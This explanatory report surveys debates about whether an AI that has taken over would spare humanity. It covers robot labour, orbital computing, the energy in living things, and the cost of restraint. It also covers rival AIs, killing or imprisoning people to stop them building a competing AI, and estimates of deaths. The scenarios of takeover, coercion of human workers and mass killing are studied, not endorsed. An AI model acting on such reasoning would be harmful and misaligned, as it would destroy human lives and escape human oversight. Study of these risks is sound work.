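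Humanoid robots could in principle take over the work that people do around other machines, and their numbers are growing much faster, from a tiny base. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) cites estimates from the market research firm IDC that manufacturers shipped about 25,000 in the first half of 2026, more than five times as many as a year earlier. IDC expects them to ship more than 750,000 a year by 2030. But about 70% of the 2026 machines went to laboratories, schools, exhibitions and data-collection centres. Those at work each do one narrow job. For example, a robot called Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic crates in a warehouse in Georgia, a small volume for a large distribution centre. Analysts at Gartner expect fewer than 20 companies to use humanoids in full production in factories or supply chains by 2028.

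Companies plan to build and use far more humanoid robots. Tesla has started early production of its Optimus robot on a line that could eventually make a million a year, though Elon Musk expects it to take a year or longer to reach that rate (Owens, 2026, *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*). The logistics company GXO aims to put up to 1,000 humanoids in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed (Robotics & Automation News, 2026, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*).

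Chip plants and power supply are harder to assess, because nobody seems to have counted which steps still need people. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* is a debate on this question between Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI. Lee supposes that chip plants have already automated most routine tasks, and that people remain for the unexpected ones. He thinks that if everyone in the industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on workers' unwritten knowledge, because chip plants can't keep up with demand. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits, discusses how much a sector would still produce if all its workers stopped working, which is currently nothing in every major sector.

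The forecast by Richards and colleagues has held up after three years. By September 2026 OpenAI could set about 10,000 AI agents to work on one mathematical problem, while humanoid robots were still moving crates. Whether the forecast continues to hold depends on what limits robots. Cotra thinks it is mostly their software, in which case robots should improve as fast as AI. Lee blames hands that can't feel properly, short battery life and frequent breakdowns, which better software may not fix quickly. He gives less than a 10% chance that AI will be able to sustain itself without people within 20 years, and his middle estimate is 50 years. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to do so within ten years.

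Under IDC's forecast, shipments would roughly double every year until 2030. If they kept doubling, the world would have made about 50 million humanoids by the end of 2035. Cotra guesses that today's AI needs tens of millions of people to keep it going, so her date is arithmetically possible. But the robots would have to be able to do those people's work and last more than a year or two. The checkpoints have been less useful than Richards and colleagues hoped. China has had a national strategy to spread robots for ten years, and buyers elsewhere are treating each advance as a reason to order more.

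### How many people an AI would need

Tens of millions of workers are less than 1% of humanity. They depend on farmers, teachers and doctors, so an AI would have to keep more people than that alive, but possibly still far fewer than 8 billion. Lee thinks that long before robots can do everything, an AI could run a society by directing people through cameras and earpieces, if people put up with it. Cotra likewise thinks that AI could take over the world and keep control while people still did key physical jobs. AI would then need to keep the workers alive but could deny them freedom, as humans do with cattle.

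The fewer people an AI needs, the less its dependence on them protects humanity. Cotra points out that an AI that needed only a few thousand people could manage with a small group of willing or coerced helpers. Human workers would also need little land. On a plant diet, 50 million people could live on about 55,000 square kilometres of cropland, roughly 0.1% of the world's farmland, and ten thousand could live on 11 square kilometres.

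## Resources in space and the cost of sparing Earth

An AI that could do without human workers could also leave the planet, whereas people can't stay away for long without taking part of the biosphere with them. From 1991 to 1993 eight people lived sealed inside Biosphere 2, a 1.3-hectare glass complex in Arizona with crops, a small rainforest and an artificial sea. They were often hungry, and after 16 months the oxygen level had fallen from 21% to about 14%, so the managers pumped more in. A computer in orbit needs only a solar panel, a radiator to shed its heat and some protection from radiation.

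Space also has far more energy. About 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sun's light reach the Earth, and nearly all the rest escapes into space. Solar panels also do better above the air. A satellite that follows the line between day and night is in sunlight almost all the time, and receives nearly seven times as much light per square metre as a sunny place on the ground. If machines found space a better place for panels than farmland, they could keep growing without starving anyone. (Bardi's hope that machines would leave the cloudy regions to people rests on this.)

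### Data centres in orbit

On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites in the United States, allowed SpaceX to launch up to a million orbiting data centres (*FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). The satellites in the network, which SpaceX calls Starmind, would measure 70 to 75 metres, orbit at heights of 500 to 1,002 kilometres, and avoid the physical and regulatory limits on data centres on the ground (Szondy, 2026, *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*). SpaceX must have the first one in orbit by November 2033 and the whole network by November 2040 (Neenan, 2026, *FCC Approves SpaceX to Launch 1 Million Orbital Data Centers*).

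Other companies are making similar plans. Nvidia has unveiled a computing platform for the Starmind satellites that it designed with SpaceX (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). Google has booked a heavy rocket for its own project, Suncatcher (Jewett, 2026, *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*). The startup Starcloud raised another $250 million in August (Jewett, 2026, *Starcloud Adds $250M to Series A at a $2.3B Valuation*). Experts still disagree about whether orbital data centers are an opportunity or hype (Wainscott-Sargent, 2026, *Are Orbital Data Centers the Next Frontier of AI Infrastructure?*).

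Whether computing in orbit pays depends mostly on the price of a launch. If the equipment uses 100 watts per kilogram, each kilowatt weighs 10 kilograms and costs $15,000 to launch at $1,500 a kilogram, a low price for a large rocket in recent years. On the ground, a kilowatt running for five years would use about $2,600 of electricity at $60 per megawatt-hour. The two costs would be equal at a launch price of about $260 a kilogram. In 2025, Google's engineers estimated that orbit could compete at around $200 a kilogram, which they thought possible by the mid-2030s. But the chips cost tens of thousands of dollars per kilowatt, so a company that can't get a grid connection might pay for the launch well before then.

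Cooling adds weight but doesn't rule the idea out. A satellite using 100 kilowatts would need about 330 square metres of solar panels but a radiator only about a quarter of that size.

A million satellites of that size would use 100 gigawatts, nearly twice what all data centres used in 2025. The network would save little land, because solar farms on about 0.02% of the world's farmland could supply the same power. The Secure World Foundation and the American Astronomical Society have raised concerns about collisions, astronomy, and the effects of re-entering satellites on the atmosphere. If each satellite weighed a tonne and lasted five years, 200,000 tonnes a year would burn up in the upper atmosphere, more than ten times the mass that meteors bring in. Much of the satellite material would be aluminium, which forms an oxide that may damage the ozone layer.

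### Why Earth would come first

Factories on Earth will build all of these satellites. To match the power of solar panels on all the world's farmland, a machine economy would have to launch about 5 billion tonnes of equipment. With 100 tonnes on each rocket and one launch a minute, that would take about 90 years. Growth on that scale needs mines and factories in space, which nobody has built. They could be on the Moon, where lifting a tonne off the surface takes about a twentieth of the energy it takes on Earth.

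Earth's head start matters because growth compounds. Suppose the first factories on the Moon were a millionth the size of Earth's industry, and both doubled every year. The Moon's industry would take 20 years to reach the current size of Earth's, while energy use on Earth would reach the dangerous heat limits in about half that time. An AI could close the gap by shipping more machinery to the Moon, but it would need a large industry on Earth to make that machinery. Earth also has rich ores, plenty of water, and air that helps with cooling. An AI in a hurry would therefore use Earth first and the Moon later, even if it expected to do nearly everything in space eventually.

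People are therefore most at risk early on, when the AI has few resources beyond Earth's. In 2023, Nate Soares and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had led safety work at OpenAI, argued at length about how much the AI would lose by taking care not to harm people.

### The sun and the trees

Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, disagrees with people who expect an AI indifferent to humans and all other life to leave the Earth alone and mine asteroids, since the Earth has so little of the solar system's energy. He argues that the AI would want the sun too, and that the Earth would freeze if the AI surrounded the sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere). He adds that the AI could take the energy in living things as well as the sun's, if living things hold more energy than it takes to collect them.

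Soares says that burning a square metre of the biosphere gives about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, but cautions that the number is from memory. The claim is easy to check, because living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon and burning them would release about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon.

| What burns | Energy released | The same energy as sunlight |
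|---|---|---|
| An average square metre of land | 120 megajoules | About 8 days on that square metre |
| A square metre of tropical rainforest | 600 megajoules | More than a month on that square metre |
| All living things | 2 × 10²² joules | About a day and a half on the whole Earth |
| All human bodies | 3 × 10¹⁸ joules | About 15 seconds on the whole Earth |

Soares was roughly right about land. The figure for the whole Earth is lower because the oceans hold little living matter, and because it includes sunlight that clouds and air block before it reaches the ground. An AI would have no reason to hunt people for fuel, because burning the forests and crops would give it nearly all the energy in living matter. People would starve as a result.

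The value of the energy in living things depends on the size of the AI's economy. All living things together could supply humanity's present energy use for about 30 years. But the coal, oil and gas in the ground hold about 30 times as much energy and are easier to collect, and every 50 millionths of a second the sun gives off as much energy as the whole biosphere contains. Even so, felling and moving timber takes only a small part of the energy in the wood, which meets Soares's test. An AI that gave life no weight would gain a little by burning it and would have no reason to hold back.

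### What restraint would cost

Christiano accepted that an AI takeover could easily kill billions of people, but thought the chance was closer to 50% than 99%. He asked Soares to estimate what the AI would gain by killing everyone, and his own guess was between a billionth and a trillionth of its eventual resources. He considered the energy in the biosphere negligible. He was also less concerned about a Dyson sphere than about the ordinary side effects of growing as fast as possible, such as a ruined climate. He thought keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by something closer to a month than a year.

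The cost of a delay follows from the expansion of the universe. A spacecraft that left now could never reach a galaxy more than about 17 billion light-years away, however fast it went, and that limit shrinks by about one light-year every year. The volume within reach therefore shrinks by a share of about

$$\frac{3}{17\ \text{billion}}$$

a year, or one part in 5.6 billion. On a common estimate, that volume contains about 20 billion galaxies.

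| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Galaxies lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 part in 67 billion | 0.3 |
| 1 year | 1 part in 5.6 billion | 3.6 |
| 3 years | 1 part in 1.9 billion | 11 |

These figures support Christiano's guess. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research later suggested that sheltering people while industry spread would probably take less than a month. In a comment on the piece on another site, he added that growing in space and leaving the Earth intact would probably delay the AI by less than a year, and at most three.

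An AI that kept people alive using as few resources as possible might not spare anything else. It could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere while people lived on in a shelter, or it could scan their brains and run copies of them on a computer, which Greenblatt thinks might take only a trillionth of its resources. Unlike gorillas, which survive because some of their forest remains, people might survive the loss of every forest.

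Christiano argues that, since sparing Earth would take so small a share of an AI's resources, the outcome depends on whether the AI has a slight preference for or against people's survival, which Soares had hardly discussed. Humanity would spend more than a trillionth of its income, about $100 a year, on many things it cares little about, including the welfare of fictional characters. An AI might also have selfish reasons to spare people, since it could one day meet aliens who would reward it for keeping humans alive or judge it by how it had treated the species that made it.

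Soares replied that his post was only about an AI with no concern for humans. He thought it fairly likely that an AI would care a little about something like humans, but expected it to build an improved version of them to suit itself, which he would still count as killing us.

### Whether a little concern is enough

Yudkowsky returned to the question in 2024, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. An AI that built a Dyson sphere but left a hole for the Earth's sunlight would give up 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's energy. Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, had $170 billion at the time, and the same share of that is $77. Yudkowsky points out that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he is rich. If he did send it, the reason would mainly be that he wanted to. Yudkowsky meant this only as an answer to the argument that a large solar system makes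 an indifferent AI safe.

Readers objected to the comparison on several grounds.

- **Arnault does give money away.** One commenter put his donations at around $100 million, which is more than a million times $77. Others answered that he gives to causes he has chosen, and people can't count on being among them.
- **There is only one Earth.** If Arnault gave $77 to everyone, it would cost more than three times his fortune, but the AI would have to spare only one planet. One reply was that humans would not be the only ones with a claim. The AI might feel it owed as much to the many earlier AI models that led to it.
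- **People already have the sunlight.** Asking a powerful stranger to leave you something is a smaller request than asking for a gift.
- **The share is much smaller than Yudkowsky says.** If an AI could reach other galaxies, the Earth's sunlight would be a vastly smaller part of its income than 4.5 parts in 10 billion.

A commenter who was sceptical for a different reason pointed out that leaving a hole in the sphere for sunlight wouldn't be enough to spare the Earth. The collectors would turn the sunlight they absorbed into heat, and if they were inside the Earth's orbit, they would send about as much energy towards the Earth as the sun does now. Together with the sunlight coming through the hole, this would double the energy the Earth receives and warm it by more than 50 degrees. The AI would have to direct the heat elsewhere, although that would still take a very small share of its resources.

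These objections weaken the analogy but not Yudkowsky's claim that an AI with no concern for people would not leave a gap for sunlight to reach Earth. They do show that Arnault's behavior is a poor guide to how an AI with a little concern for people, the kind Christiano's argument is about, would act.

A better criticism of Christiano came in the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents spends the whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. Similarly, an AI that liked having humans around, but liked what it could make from a galaxy more, would choose the galaxy over the humans, even if that galaxy were only a billionth of what it owned. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of concern, one that leads an AI to spend a small share of its resources on people however rich it gets. He says that even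 people who try to do the most good overall mostly wouldn't kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy.

Humans have both kinds of motive. They set aside national parks and enforce laws against murder regardless of what the land or the victim is worth, but they have also let many species die out that they would have preferred to keep, because each time they valued something else slightly more. Which kind an AI would have depends on its training and can't be worked out from physics or ecology.

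An AI might also not want the last billionth at all. One of Yudkowsky's critics gave the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. It often gave away points near the end of a game it was sure to win, because its training rewarded winning regardless of the margin. Stockfish, a chess program, instead fights for nearly every pawn. Yudkowsky expects companies to keep building AIs that push hard toward their goals, because those AIs solve harder problems and earn more. If even one of many AIs wanted everything, the others would have to stop it, as in Hendrycks's argument about selection.

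### When AIs race each other

The most likely reason for people to die after a takeover, in Christiano's view, is conflict between powerful AIs. Delaying growth by a month costs an AI that rules alone a tiny share of its resources, but it could cost one of two rivals most of what they are competing for. Suppose two equal AIs each double in size every $D$ days, and one of them pauses for $d$ days to protect people. Its share of the total then falls from half to

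$$\frac{1}{1+2^{\,d/D}}$$

| Time to double | Share left after a one-month pause |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 49% |
| 1 month | 33% |
| 1 week | 5% |

If the larger AI could then defeat the smaller one, an AI that paused could lose everything. So even an AI that cared quite a lot about people might not risk protecting them. Companies that want to be more careful with AI today face a similar problem when their competitors won't wait.

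Rivals could agree to pause together, so that each would again lose almost nothing by pausing. They would need to trust each other or have a way to check for cheating. Soares doubted that there would be a long fight over resources, because he expected one AI to gain a decisive lead quickly. Another commenter warned that an agreement might not help people, since several AIs could divide the universe among themselves and leave humans out of the talks.

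Impatience would have a similar effect to rivalry. If an AI discounted the future at 8% a year, it would lose about 0.6% of everything it wanted by waiting a month. Greenblatt notes that an AI this impatient would also have less to gain from taking over and would be more willing to accept a deal from people.

### People as makers of a rival AI

Soares gives another reason, unrelated to food, land or energy, why an indifferent AI might kill people. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the second could threaten the first even if humans alone did not. He thinks killing people would be easier than watching all of them closely enough to catch every attempt, especially since some would try to avoid detection.

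This would hold even if people needed no space or food. Here the comparison with animals makes people look safer than they are. Gorillas have never been able to build anything that could threaten humans, so humans have had no such reason to get rid of them. The closest human parallel is how states treat each other. In 1981 Israel bombed a nuclear reactor that Iraq was building because it feared that Iraq would use it to make weapons.

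An AI might destroy people's means of making a rival instead of killing them, as Israel did when it bombed the reactor. Without the chip plants and the existing data centres, people might need decades to make one. Carl Shulman, a researcher who agreed with Christiano "approximately in full", wrote in the comments on Soares's post that several superintelligent AIs could police each human without using many more resources than the human's own upkeep requires.

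At 10 kilowatts per person, that policing would take about four times as much energy as humanity uses now. An AI that had just taken over, with an economy about the size of ours, could not spare that much. One that had captured all the sun's energy would use less than a trillionth of it for this. The motive for killing people would therefore be strongest early on, when the AI was still on Earth and a rival could catch up. If it still needed human workers then, it couldn't kill everyone, but it might kill or imprison the people who knew how to build AI.

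Violence also has disadvantages for the attacker. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared the situation to the United States and Costa Rica. The United States could easily invade, but has little to gain and would lose the trust of other countries. An AI that killed people might likewise frighten other AIs. Opponents replied that an AI with advanced enough technology could kill everyone before anyone could resist, so it would lose almost nothing. This reply addresses resistance, but losing the trust of other AIs would still matter if they were powerful enough.

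### Estimates of how many people would die

The numerical estimates below come from several people in these discussions, and all assume that a misaligned AI, one with goals its makers did not intend, has taken over.

| Who | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | About a 50% chance that billions die |
| Greenblatt, in a comment on Soares's post | 50% chance that more than 99% of people die, and about 33% that everyone does |
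| Greenblatt, after editing the comment | 40% chance that more than half die, and 20% that more than 99% do |
| Greenblatt, in his 2025 notes | Half of all people die on average, with a 25% chance of extinction |
| Greenblatt, in a later comment on the notes | 35% chance that industrial expansion kills more than half, and 25% chance of something like extinction |
| Levin, 2026 | About 89% of people die on average |

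Greenblatt's 2025 estimate combined a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion, about 4% from AIs that want to kill or remake people, and 5% from killing as a way of winning or keeping power. He based the 15% on an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small reason to keep people alive, such as its own concern or the prospect of trade, and a further chance that this reason would be enough. In a later comment, he raised his estimate of the risk from expansion. He counts changing someone into a very different person against their will as death, but not copying them to a computer if they would accept that.

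Others were much less hopeful that an AI would spare humans for small reasons. One reader of the notes gave no more than a 10 to 15% chance that an AI would care even a little, mostly because aliens might offer something in exchange. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives Soares and Yudkowsky's view that survival is possible but that AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone.

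John Clark Levin, replying to Greenblatt, thinks that almost everyone would die or almost nobody would. He gives a 29% chance of extinction or near-extinction, a 63% chance that AI kills fewer than 1% of people, and an 8% chance of anything in between. These figures include futures in which AI never takes over. He compares this with air accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because few crashes are violent enough to kill some passengers but gentle enough to spare the rest.

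Levin also doubts that people would wait quietly while industry spread around them. If the oceans were about to boil, they would fight as hard as they could. They might stop the AI before it had a decisive advantage, and if they failed, it would have a new reason to kill the survivors. On this view, restraint that delays an AI by only a month helps people only if it starts before the fighting.
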